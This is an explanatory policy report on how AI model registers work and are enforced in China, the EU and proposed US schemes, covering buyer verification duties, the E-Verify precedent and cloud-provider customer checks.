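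The 2026 campaign began on 30 April and was to last four months. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reported that the first phase again covered failures to complete model filing. By early July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Merits & Tree. That is about ten times the 1,398 entries on the two lists at the end of April.

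The 14,000 include products with weak moderation, missing labels or tampered training data, and some of those products may well have had valid filings. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten Chinese AI services were unregistered. It does suggest that many AI products in China operate outside the lists, but nobody can use it to estimate how many because it isn't broken down by violation.

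Mondaq's guide describes an unnamed company that connected its app to a filed model through an API and assumed it had nothing more to do. Inspectors disagreed and made the company correct the problem. The case shows officials applying the rules to deployers as well as to developers of large models.

Officials also rely on tips. Since June 2026, the CAC's reporting centre has had a special section for complaints about AI apps, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a Special Reporting Area*. Users can therefore report an app there if they can't find it on the list.

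The sanctions depend on which law the company has broken. Where no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures allow a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, its service can be suspended. For a commercial app, suspension is a much bigger threat than New York's fine of $1,000 a day. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other organisations take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would usually mean blocking it.

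### Whether the filed model is still the one in use

A filing number proves that a company filed a service under a certain name and that officials accepted it, but not that the same model is still running. The digits in Tongyi Qianwen's number point to September 2023, yet the number appeared in iPhone records three years later, after Alibaba had released several new generations of the model. The number almost certainly identifies a product line, and a customer can't tell from it which version officials tested.

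Companies must file changes as well as new services, so the CAC's own records may be more up to date than its public list. But there is no fixed rule for when retraining requires a new filing, so a developer has some room to decide that an update is minor. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, raises a similar concern in *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of China's national safety standard for these services. The translators doubt that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and revise their models so often.

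The regulator can check more than a user can. Under Article 19, companies must cooperate with inspections, explain the sources and scale of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. An inspector could in principle compare the running model with the filed one. A user could only test the model's answers, which gives much less certainty than access to the company's servers.

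### Content control

The filing system also controls what content AI services can generate. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also bans violent and pornographic material and requires steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Officials can check compliance with all of these rules in one review, which is why a company's application includes its list of blocked keywords.

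Critics say this makes filing a tool of censorship. ABC Color describes the content rules as part of Beijing's system for controlling information on the internet. A developer that wants a number has a strong incentive to block anything politically doubtful, including accurate answers, because a refusal is less likely to jeopardize its filing.

Merits & Tree defends filing because it lets regulators learn the basic facts about a service and deal with its risks early, and helps the industry develop in a healthy way. Officials make a similar case for the 2026 campaign, which Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes as a response to disinformation, violations of children's rights and other harms.

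Both descriptions fit the rules, but the critics are right that political control is central to them. Article 4 lists it first, and influence over public opinion triggers the duty to file. The public sees only the services that passed, so it can't tell whether a missing one gave dangerous medical advice or discussed a banned subject.

Another government could copy the filing numbers, the public list and the duty to display the numbers without copying the content rules. But it would need a different test for who has to file, because the Interim Measures apply only when a company offers a service to the public. A Chinese company could train an extremely capable model, let only its own researchers use it and never need a number.

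## What must each party check under the European Union's AI Act?

Under the European Union's AI Act, public bodies are the only buyers that must deal with a register. From 2 December 2027, they may not use a high-risk AI system if they find that it is missing from an EU database. Private buyers don't have to check a system's registration, documents or markings. Importers and distributors must check the documents and markings but not the registration, whereas app stores in China have to check filings.

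Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models follow a separate procedure under the Act. They notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which must publish a list of these models. The database covers AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing, whatever model they run on.

Most duties in both procedures fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. A company that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model is the tool's provider, even though it only deploys the model. The Act calls the employer who uses the finished tool the "deployer".

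### Notifying the Commission about a model

A developer has to notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". This is a tenth of New York's threshold. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros at the time. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with too little revenue for New York's register may still have to notify the Commission.

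*Article 52* of the AI Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission from when the model reaches the threshold, or from when it becomes known that it will. Developers usually plan how much computing power a training run needs, so the two weeks can begin before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

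The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. These powers help with completeness only if the Commission or the panel already knows the model exists. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It sets no date for the first edition and doesn't specify what an entry contains. Whether the Commission has published the list is unconfirmed, so the lack of a public entry for a model is not evidence that its developer failed to notify the Commission. The Commission does publish the names of companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but signing the code doesn't count as notifying the Commission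 about a model.

Unlike New York's list, this one will name models, so a customer could look up the model itself. If a model is missing, though, it will still be hard to tell why. The European Commission states in its answers to common questions that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the Act only from 2 August 2027. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. And because Article 52 protects trade secrets, the Commission may have to leave out a model that its developer has notified to it but not yet announced.

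### A contact inside the EU

Article 54 makes foreign developers easier to reach than they are under New York's law, because it requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before marketing a general-purpose model there. Some open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt.

The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations. It keeps a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years. It also gives information on reasoned request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider. It can also ask for a copy of the written mandate, which is the simplest way to confirm that the representative acts for the provider.

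If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could expose a developer that has not notified its model, although a company will rarely choose a representative likely to report it. A developer that ignores the Act altogether won't appoint a representative. Article 54 doesn't require anyone to publish the representative's name, so a customer would have to ask for it.

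### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine a developer for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model through an API or through deeper access, such as to its source code, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

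The Commission also supervises some systems built on these models. According to the amended Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, its AI Office is responsible when the same company or group made both the model and the system, with exceptions including critical infrastructure and the justice system. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would enforce the tool's registration, but a Danish authority would do so if a Danish company built the tool on OpenAI's model.

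### Registering a high-risk system

Registration in the database depends on a system's intended use, not on the computing power used to train its model. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which include school admissions, hiring, access to public benefits, policing and border control. Before marketing a system for one of these uses, the provider or its EU representative must register the company and the system. AI inside a regulated product such as a medical device can also be high-risk, but being in such a product doesn't by itself require registration in this database.

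According to activeMind.legal's *Article 49*, before switching on an AI system, a public authority must also register itself, select the system in the database and register its use. Residents could then find out which AI systems their council uses, at least for purposes the Act considers high-risk.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what a provider's entry must contain:

- contact details for the provider and any EU representative
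- the system's trade name and an "unambiguous reference" for tracing it
- its purpose, the data it uses and how it works
- its status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled
- the EU countries where it is available
- any outside certificate, with its number and expiry date
- the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system complies with the Act

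A customer could use these fields to check a system's status, which isn't possible with New York's list of names or China's first list. But no field identifies the general-purpose model inside the system. A hiring tool could switch to another company's model without its entry showing the change, and a customer couldn't trace the tool to the Commission's list of models.

Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, providers enter the data themselves. The Act doesn't require an official to approve an entry before it appears. Usually no outsider has assessed the system either, because the Act can currently require an outside certifier for only one Annex III use, biometrics. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so it has a much stronger reason to file than under New York's daily penalty.

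### Entries the public can't see

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure, non-public section. According to ai-act-law.eu, only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read it. The entries also leave out how the system works, any certificate and the declaration of conformity. A police force's own entry omits the summary of its fundamental rights assessment. Secrecy could justify hiding these details from suspects, but it is a weaker reason to omit them from a section that only supervisors can read.

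A police force must select its system in the database and may not use one that it finds unregistered, but under the access rule, police forces don't appear to be among the authorities that can read the secure section. The Commission could fix this by letting a force enter a system's reference and receive a yes or no on whether it is registered.

Providers of critical infrastructure systems, such as software that controls a power grid, register at national level, so a buyer of such a system may have to consult a different register in each country. Entries for high-risk systems being tested in real-world conditions are visible only to regulators unless the provider agrees to publish them.

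### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Some companies conclude that their system poses no significant risk even though its use is listed in Annex III, for instance because the system only does narrow preparatory work. The original Act required these companies to register anyway and explain why they considered the system exempt. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators thought it would create a loophole.

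The critics had the better argument, because without these entries, a regulator who couldn't find a hiring tool in the database wouldn't know whether its provider had broken the law or had declared the tool exempt. Negotiators restored the registration duty in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. But a provider that claims its product falls outside Annex III still doesn't register.

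The final Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, shortened these entries. The provider must still state which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Omitting the summary saves little work, because the provider must still write a full assessment and show it to national authorities on request. But the public no longer sees the reasons, and an authority in Portugal, for example, can no longer use the entries to find exempt systems sold there.

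The Omnibus also postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the main duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to register, which is in Section 5, or the database, which is in another chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the database article starts to apply.

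The database was not ready by then. Henning (2026) reports in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission intends to open it only in the second half of 2027, and that companies might technically have to register before it exists.

More likely, nobody has to register yet. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the Omnibus generally exempts from the Act systems that reach the market before the new dates. The exemption is imprecise because it refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and different parts of that chapter have different dates. Still, a regulator would find it hard to punish a company for not using a database that the Commission hadn't built. Delaying the database beyond 2 December 2027 would be more serious, because public bodies might then be unable to use new systems that their suppliers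 had no way to register.

The exemption for older systems will also leave lasting gaps in the database. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the deadline stays outside the Act unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so if a provider lawfully sold one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without registering it. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system marketed before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Critics also fear that companies will rush risky products to market to qualify for the exemption.

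Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. For other systems, a missing entry may be lawful as long as the provider can argue that its updates have not significantly changed the design. This test is generous to providers, whose software may change every few weeks.

### Checks along the supply chain

The Act borrows most of its supply-chain checks from EU rules for physical goods. An importer is an EU business that markets a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. A distributor is any other business that supplies the system further down the chain.

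| Party | What it must check | Must it check registration? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | The conformity assessment, technical documentation and declaration of conformity | Yes. It registers the system, or checks its own details in the provider's entry |
| Importer | The same documents, the CE marking, the instructions and the appointment of a representative | No |
| Distributor | The CE marking, declaration and instructions, and certain duties of the provider and importer | No |
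| Public body using the system | The provider's entry in the database | Yes |
| Private business using the system | None of these | No |

Providers use the CE marking to declare that a product meets EU rules. For software, the marking can be digital, for example on a screen that users can easily open. Anyone can copy the marking, so the declaration of conformity is better evidence. An importer that has good reason to think a system or its documents have been falsified must not put the system on the market until it complies.

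Articles 23 and 24 don't tell importers and distributors to consult the database, which seems odd because the lookup would take a few minutes. They already have the system's name and documents, and a public entry will include a copy of the declaration that they could compare with their own. An importer might still check voluntarily, since it is easier to drop a doubtful product before selling it than afterwards.

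If a foreign company sells directly to European customers over the internet, as many AI companies do, there is no importer or distributor to make these checks. The provider of a high-risk system still needs an EU representative, but the customer may be the only other party that looks at the paperwork.

### A city buys a benefits system

Suppose in spring 2028 the city of Porto wants software that assesses applications for housing assistance. A Canadian company makes it, and a Portuguese reseller brings it to the EU market. Annex III lists deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so the system is probably high-risk. The reseller counts as the importer and should already have checked the documents and the CE marking.

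Porto should first ask when this type of system reached the EU market and whether its design has changed significantly since. If it was on sale before 2 December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly, the city can probably use it without an entry until August 2030. Porto should ask for dated evidence, because the supplier has an interest in calling the product old.

If the system is new, the city searches the database for its trade name and reference. It checks that the provider matches the company in the contract, that Portugal is among the countries listed and that the status is current. It should also check whether the entry claims an exemption. That would be a warning sign, because the Act always treats a system for an Annex III use as high-risk if it profiles individuals, and software that judges applicants from their personal details almost certainly profiles them.

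The city then registers its own use. Its entry contains the web address of the provider's entry, a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where applicable, a summary of its data protection assessment. Requiring the web address makes it hard for the city to skip checking that the provider registered, because an unregistered provider has no entry to link to.

If Porto finds no entry for the system and no lawful reason for its absence, it must not use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out this rule, which applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The city must inform the provider or the distributor, but the article doesn't require it to tell a regulator. A supplier could lose one contract and keep selling the unregistered system to private customers. Porto would do more good by also reporting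 the missing entry to the national authority, which can investigate and fine the provider. Portuguese law determines whether, and how much, the city itself could be fined for using an unregistered system, because the Act leaves fines on public bodies to each country.

### What a private buyer need not check

A supermarket chain that buys hiring software has no duty to look it up in the database or to verify its CE marking. It doesn't have to register its own use either, though Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that private deployers may do so. Article 26 does require the chain, among other things, to follow the instructions for use and to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system. It could meet all of these duties with a system that the provider never registered.

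A private buyer loses this freedom if it takes on another role. If the chain sells the software to other shops under its own brand, or modifies it in certain ways, it becomes a provider and must register the system. A contractor that runs a high-risk system on behalf of a public authority must register its use before it starts. Article 26's ban on using unregistered systems mentions only public bodies, so it may not bind the contractor directly. In practice the contractor is in much the same position as Porto, because it can't register its use of a system that isn't in the database.

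## Would requiring buyers to check make developers register?

Requiring buyers to check would probably make developers register if the developers sell to businesses and the government penalises at least some of the buyers who don't check. New York's Act puts no such duty on buyers, and Europe's rule for public bodies doesn't start until December 2027, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The best evidence is on E-Verify, the online system US employers use to check whether new staff have permission to work. E-Verify is fast and rarely turns away lawful workers, but in 2008 it cleared about half of the unauthorised workers whose details employers entered.

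### From a ban on use to a duty on businesses

The earliest version of the proposal was the broadest. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Only developers of large models would have to register, but the ban on use would cover companies, individuals and governments. Customers could ask a developer for evidence that it had registered.

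Taken literally, this would mean that a student who asked an unregistered chatbot for help with an essay was breaking the law. McKernon and colleagues softened it in 2024. They still applied the duty to individuals, with small or fixed fines, but thought prosecuting every member of the public would waste public money and expected the rule to work mainly between businesses. By 2026 Hadfield was proposing penalties only for commercial buyers who fail to verify that a model has a valid registration.

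The 2024 version has the most detail. Most of the register would be confidential, but anyone could search a public database to see whether a developer had registered a particular model. Each model would have a unique identifier. The register's administrators would also give developers a digital certificate and design a stamp or logo for them to show customers.

Organisations that used an unregistered model would pay fines that rose with the scale of their use and, for large organisations, with annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues suggest fining major violators a substantial share of turnover, but don't give a percentage. The duties on buyers could begin 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give the government time to explain them. Developers that failed to register would also face fines, but only as a backup, because the proposal relies mainly on lost sales to make them register.

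### Why lost sales might work

A business that could be fined for using an unregistered model has a reason to look the model up before buying. If the model isn't there, the business can buy a competitor's. A developer that stays off the register therefore loses customers, while registering is a fairly light burden because it only requires disclosing information. The developer also faces pressure from software companies that build on its model, since they have to satisfy their own business customers.

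The best argument for requiring buyers to check is that it also works on foreign developers. New York may have trouble collecting a fine from an unregistered developer with no office in the state, but it could easily fine a Manhattan bank that bought the developer's model. Hadfield points out that registration would in practice become a condition of selling in the country.

She also expects the state to need fewer inspectors, because thousands of buyers would do the checking. McKernon and colleagues make the same argument by pointing to the US tax authority, whose budget and number of auditors limit its enforcement. The comparison is weak because a tax authority has to watch millions of taxpayers, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a regulator could contact all of them in a day. Buyers are far more numerous than developers, and they have little reason to fear a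 fine if nobody inspects them.

### What E-Verify caught and missed

E-Verify is one of the precedents McKernon and colleagues cite. An employer enters a new employee's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status, and the system compares them with government records. If the details don't match, the employee receives a provisional rejection, which they can contest. If they don't contest it, or they contest it and lose, the rejection becomes final and the employer is supposed to dismiss them.

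GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that E-Verify immediately confirmed about 97.4% of almost 8.2 million new hires as authorized to work in fiscal year 2009.

The most useful test of E-Verify's accuracy is Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), which the research company wrote for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Westat analysed 9.4 million cases from July 2004 to June 2008, surveyed 2,320 employers online, visited 109 and interviewed 424 workers whom the system had provisionally rejected. Westat could not directly observe which workers had permission to work, so it estimated this with a statistical model that also drew on sources such as the Census Bureau. The table shows its estimates for the 1.7 million cases that employers submitted from April to June 2008.

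| | Cleared at first | Not cleared at first |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with permission | 93.1% | 0.7% |
| Workers without permission | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Workers without permission to work made up 6.2% of E-Verify cases. Westat estimated that E-Verify cleared about 54% of them, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. The main reason was identity fraud. A worker could present convincing documents with the details of a real person who had permission, and those details would match the government's records.

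The overall results looked much better. About 97% of the clearances were correct, but only because the great majority of workers had permission. A register of AI models could mislead in the same way. If 99% of lookups found a registered model, that would show that most buyers use registered models, but not that the lookups catch unregistered ones.

According to a later figure from USCIS, the immigration agency that runs E-Verify, about 94% of the system's final rejections in 2009 were correct. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) explains that this figure isn't comparable with the 54%, because it covers only workers whom E-Verify rejected and leaves out everyone it wrongly cleared.

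Ten years on, E-Verify still had trouble establishing identity. For some documents, it retrieves a photo from government records, and the employer compares it by eye with the one on the employee's document. The department's inspector general found in *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (DHS OIG, 2021) that USCIS had no way to monitor whether employers did this properly. In fiscal year 2019, the system cleared about 280,000 non-citizens without any photo comparison, though many of them probably had permission to work. Most workers prove their identity with a driver's licence, for which E-Verify had no photos.

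Identity fraud is also possible in AI. As with China's filing numbers, a reseller could quote a registered model's identifier while running an unregistered one, and the buyer would have no photo to compare. McKernon and colleagues recognise that certificates must be hard to counterfeit but leave the method to future innovation.

### Buyers who would rather not know

E-Verify also depends on employers following the rules, and some don't. About 8% of employers in Westat's online survey admitted that they had never dismissed workers after a final rejection. The true figure may be higher, since employers had little reason to admit this.

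Arizona required all employers to use E-Verify by 2008, yet a kitchen manager at a restaurant chain there has admitted overseeing the hiring of mostly undocumented workers with fraudulent documents. The chain had 14 locations around Phoenix, according to *E-Verify flaws exposed in ICE raid at Phoenix sports grill* (Gonzalez and Ruelas, 2026). A business could have a similar motive to overlook a missing registration if the unregistered model were much cheaper.

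The system's other weakness in 2008 was low coverage. Westat estimated that employers used it to check at most 12% of the country's new hires, so a worker dismissed by one employer could easily find another that didn't check. Similarly, if only one US state, such as New York, required buyers to check registration, an unregistered developer could still sell to buyers in other states. But giving up New York's businesses would be harder for a developer than changing employers is for a worker.

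The government has had to inspect the employers as well. Many federal contractors must use E-Verify. In November 2026, officials flagged 1,579 of them, with more than $53 billion in contracts, for possibly failing to comply (Betz and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*). The contractors have until 16 December to respond.

Officials found these companies by comparing E-Verify accounts with the government's register of contractors, as Biometric Update's *US flags 1,579 federal contractors in E-Verify sweep* explains. Some appeared never to have enrolled or never to have checked a worker. Others had missing or inconsistent company numbers, so officials couldn't match their accounts to their contracts. In 2022, DHS had stopped issuing quarterly compliance reports on contractors because of problems with the data. A regulator could use the same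 method to find AI buyers who don't check, but it would need reliable company numbers, which New York's list isn't required to have.

The comparison with E-Verify may make the AI proposal look worse than it is, because a developer can register by filing a form. An unauthorised worker usually can't get permission to work that way, so a false identity may be the only way into a job. Most developers with business customers would probably register rather than cheat, though McKernon and colleagues concede that some might stay unregistered to avoid further regulation.

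### Banks, pharmacies and medical devices

The evidence from the other precedents is much thinner. McKernon and colleagues cite the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their customers are, but give no figures for what these checks cost or how much crime they prevent. Bank costs would also overstate the cost of looking up a model, because an AI buyer would only have to find an entry in a database. A bank has to assess the nature of a customer's activities, the source of their money and the risk of money laundering.

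In a closer example, Hadfield notes that a bank can face penalties if it opens an account for a business or lends to it without checking that the business is properly registered. This is a simple status check, but she doesn't report how often it catches an unregistered company either.

McKernon and colleagues also mention pharmacies, which must verify that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. This may be the best analogy for an AI buyer, since the pharmacy checks someone else's status before supplying a product. But a pharmacist handles prescriptions every day and can learn to spot a suspicious one, whereas a small company might choose an AI supplier once every three years.

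The example of medical devices supports only part of the design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of device identifiers with product names, models and versions, meant to track devices throughout their use. McKernon and colleagues cite the FDA's numbers as an example of identifiers that the public can look up, but again offer no evidence on cost or on whether hospitals use the numbers to reject unregistered devices. The number they cite is also for premarket approval, which AI registration wouldn't involve.

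A legislature could require buyers to check that developers are registered without inventing a new kind of law, because similar duties already exist. Those precedents don't show that the requirement would make developers register, so a government considering it should first run a trial with its own purchasing departments.

### When buyers can't tell whether a model should be registered

The duty would apply only to models above the register's threshold, and a buyer usually can't tell which those are. McKernon and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by computing power, number of parameters and amount of training data. Developers often keep all three secret. A buyer who can't find a model in the database doesn't know whether it is illegal to use or just too small to register.

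Under the proposal, developers would tell their large customers in writing either that the model is registered or that it doesn't have to be. This is sensible, because the developer has the training records and the customer doesn't. But the customer can't check this statement, and the developers most likely to evade registration are also the most likely to lie about the size of their model.

The register could instead list models whose developers claim to be below the threshold, much as the EU database lists systems whose providers claim an exemption. Buyers could then treat any model without an entry as suspect. But many small developers would have to file an entry only to state that they don't need to register, which would depart from the minimal register that McKernon and colleagues wanted.

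A fairer rule would protect a buyer from liability if it looked the model up, found no entry and obtained the developer's written statement that it was exempt. If the statement was false, the developer would pay the fine. The buyer would remain liable if it had good reason to disbelieve the statement, for example because the developer had said elsewhere that it used a very large amount of computing power.

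### The cost for small firms

Buyers would find it hard to know what to look up, although the lookup itself takes only a few minutes. An accountancy firm with 20 employees might use AI to read invoices, transcribe meetings and answer emails, with a different supplier for each. These suppliers may not say which models they use, and one might send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The firm would have to question every supplier, and ask again whenever a supplier changed models.

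Large companies have purchasing departments that can check whether a developer is registered. Small companies may be less likely to check, since Westat found that large employers were much more likely to enrol in E-Verify, the US system for confirming that new hires are allowed to work. Enrolment was voluntary for most employers, so the gap may partly reflect how rarely small firms hire.

McKernon and colleagues propose fines proportional to the scale of use, which would limit the penalty for a small firm but not the work of checking. Putting the duty on whoever buys directly from the developer would be simpler. The company that makes the invoice software would then check the model, and the accountants could rely on that check. This would mean far fewer checks, and fewer buyers for a regulator to inspect.

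### Suspending a model through its register entry

If buyers may use only registered models, the power to suspend a registration becomes what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". In her example, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers haven't yet tested for. Every business using a suspended model would have to stop using it, and the regulator wouldn't have to enter a data centre or win a case against a company abroad.

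How quickly this worked would depend on how often buyers checked. E-Verify has a similar problem when the government revokes someone's permission to work after they have been hired. National Law Review's *DHS Expands E-Verify Status Change Report and Substantive I-9 Violations* says that DHS has issued a report of revoked permissions since 2025, now roughly every two weeks, and that employers must check it for their own staff. Two weeks is far too long if a model is helping people attack computer networks. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status each time a customer sends the model a request.

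It is less clear what would justify a suspension. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed taking developers off the register if they filed inadequate or deceptive disclosures, which is an ordinary way to enforce a duty to disclose. Suspending a model because it is dangerous goes much further, since a developer that honestly reports a dangerous capability has done everything registration requires. If the regulator could suspend the model anyway, registration would work much like a licence, except that the regulator would decide on safety after release instead of before. That may well be a good idea, but a legislature should adopt it openly. The power to suspend would also give developers a reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities that they would then have to report.

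A mistaken suspension could do a lot of damage because one model may run inside thousands of products. A clerical error about a late renewal could disable a hospital's transcription software and a bank's fraud checks at the same time. Errors do happen in registers of this kind. If 94% of E-Verify's roughly 191,000 final rejections in 2009 were correct, more than 11,000 were wrong. Subtracting USCIS's rounded estimate of 176,000 correct rejections from the total gives about 15,000 wrong ones.

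E-Verify's rules let people keep working while they contest a provisional rejection, which is meant to protect them from the system's errors, but some employers act against them before the outcome is known. When Westat asked workers how their employers had reacted, 59 of the 161 who discussed it reported adverse treatment, such as delayed training or unpaid work. The sample wasn't representative, but AI customers might well behave the same way. A developer listed as "under review" could lose contracts before it could reply.

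The best compromise is probably to treat emergencies and paperwork separately. A late update to a registration could lead to a warning and a grace period, during which existing customers could keep using the model. A serious danger could justify an immediate suspension, with a hearing within days, and the suspension would end automatically unless the regulator renewed it. Critical services might need time to switch to another model. These safeguards would also make it harder for a government to suspend a model because it disliked the model's political output.

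Even a justified suspension would stop only the sale and lawful use of a model. The developer would still have the model and could keep running it on its own computers unless another law prevented this. Copies of an open-weight model would also remain on other people's machines.

### Services that nobody buys

A duty on commercial buyers doesn't cover people who use a free chatbot at home. A foreign developer could offer one to millions of Americans and earn money from advertising without selling the model to any American customer. A company that trains a frontier model and uses it only in its own products also has no buyer for the model.

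Hadfield and colleagues' original ban would have covered the people using the free chatbot, but it was hardly enforceable. McKernon and colleagues reply that companies that make phones or software such as search engines would face consequences for using or selling access to an unregistered model. This helps when consumers reach the model through another company's product, but not when they go directly to the developer's website.

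Only direct penalties on developers fully solve this problem, which is a good reason to treat them as more than a backup. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day is too small to make developers register. The fines that McKernon and colleagues recommend, either daily or as a percentage of annual turnover, could be large enough if the government can reach the developer's assets or revenue. If it can reach neither, it might have to order internet providers to block the service, which is much more drastic than asking businesses to look up a registration number.

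### Asking for a promise in the contract

A buyer can get some of the same protection from a warranty, a promise in a contract that a stated fact is true. The supplier could promise that every model behind its service is registered or exempt, and that it will tell the buyer within a day if a registration lapses or a regulator suspends it. If the warranty turned out to be false, the buyer could usually claim compensation, and could also end the contract if its terms allowed.

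In a warranty, a supplier can vouch for facts that it knows but a buyer couldn't work out from a list of names, such as the size of the model, any changes of model and the suppliers further up the chain. McKernon and colleagues expect these warranties to become common if buyers face fines, since similar ones are routine in many industries. They don't offer evidence on how often suppliers honor them.

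The promise protects a customer only if the company that makes it can and will pay compensation. A small reseller may not have the money, and a foreign developer may ignore a judgment. Customers that accept standard terms online usually can't negotiate new ones, so large companies would benefit most. The regulator also learns nothing from a warranty. A developer could break the same promise to 500 customers, and each might settle its claim in private.

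A buyer should therefore look up the registration and also ask for the warranty. The lookup can reveal a false claim before the buyer pays, and the warranty covers facts that aren't in the register. The hospital in Buffalo could ask for the warranty in January 2027 without waiting for a new law, but it would need a lawyer to check that the warranty covers the model's original developer as well as the company selling the assistant.

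## Can cloud providers check registration and reveal developers who have not registered?

Cloud providers could check whether developers that rent computing power from them have registered, and reveal those that have not. They are probably better placed to do this than any other business, but they could do little about developers that own their data centres. No US rule in force appears to require a cloud provider to ask whether a customer has registered as an AI developer, although a rule from November 2026 requires some data centres abroad to identify their customers for a different reason.

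A register lists only those who filed, so a regulator needs a second list, compiled for another purpose, to find those who did not. US officials, for example, compared a list of contractors with E-Verify accounts. For AI, the most useful second list would name everyone who uses enough computing power to train a frontier model. Cloud providers already hold part of that list because they need to know how many chips each customer uses to bill them.

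### How big a frontier training run is

New York's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, might perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second after the usual losses, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. At that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold in 100 days, or half as many if the chips were twice as fast.

That is about 69 million hours of chip time, so each extra dollar in the hourly price adds about $69 million to the bill. Very few customers place orders of this size, so a provider could question all of them without having to question a university laboratory that rents 50 chips.

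### Know your customer

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check customers' identities as banks do. At the time, American providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Under the scheme, a provider would convert the chip-hours it bills each customer into a total number of operations, and check any customer approaching a threshold before they reached it.

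Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing power used for GPT-4, which only a few models would have reached in 2023. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles: protecting models from theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying customers' identities and claims, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Record-keeping would change least, since providers already do it for billing. Checking registration would be part of verification, and the paper describes a very similar check. Before supplying chips for a large training run, a provider could demand proof that the developer had notified the government of the run.

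Egan and Heim were also lead authors on the 2024 paper, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for the idea. There is a little outside evidence that the idea is practical. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect the technical data involved. Microsoft, which would have to carry out the checks, has also called for them, though a large provider can handle paperwork that might burden a smaller rival.

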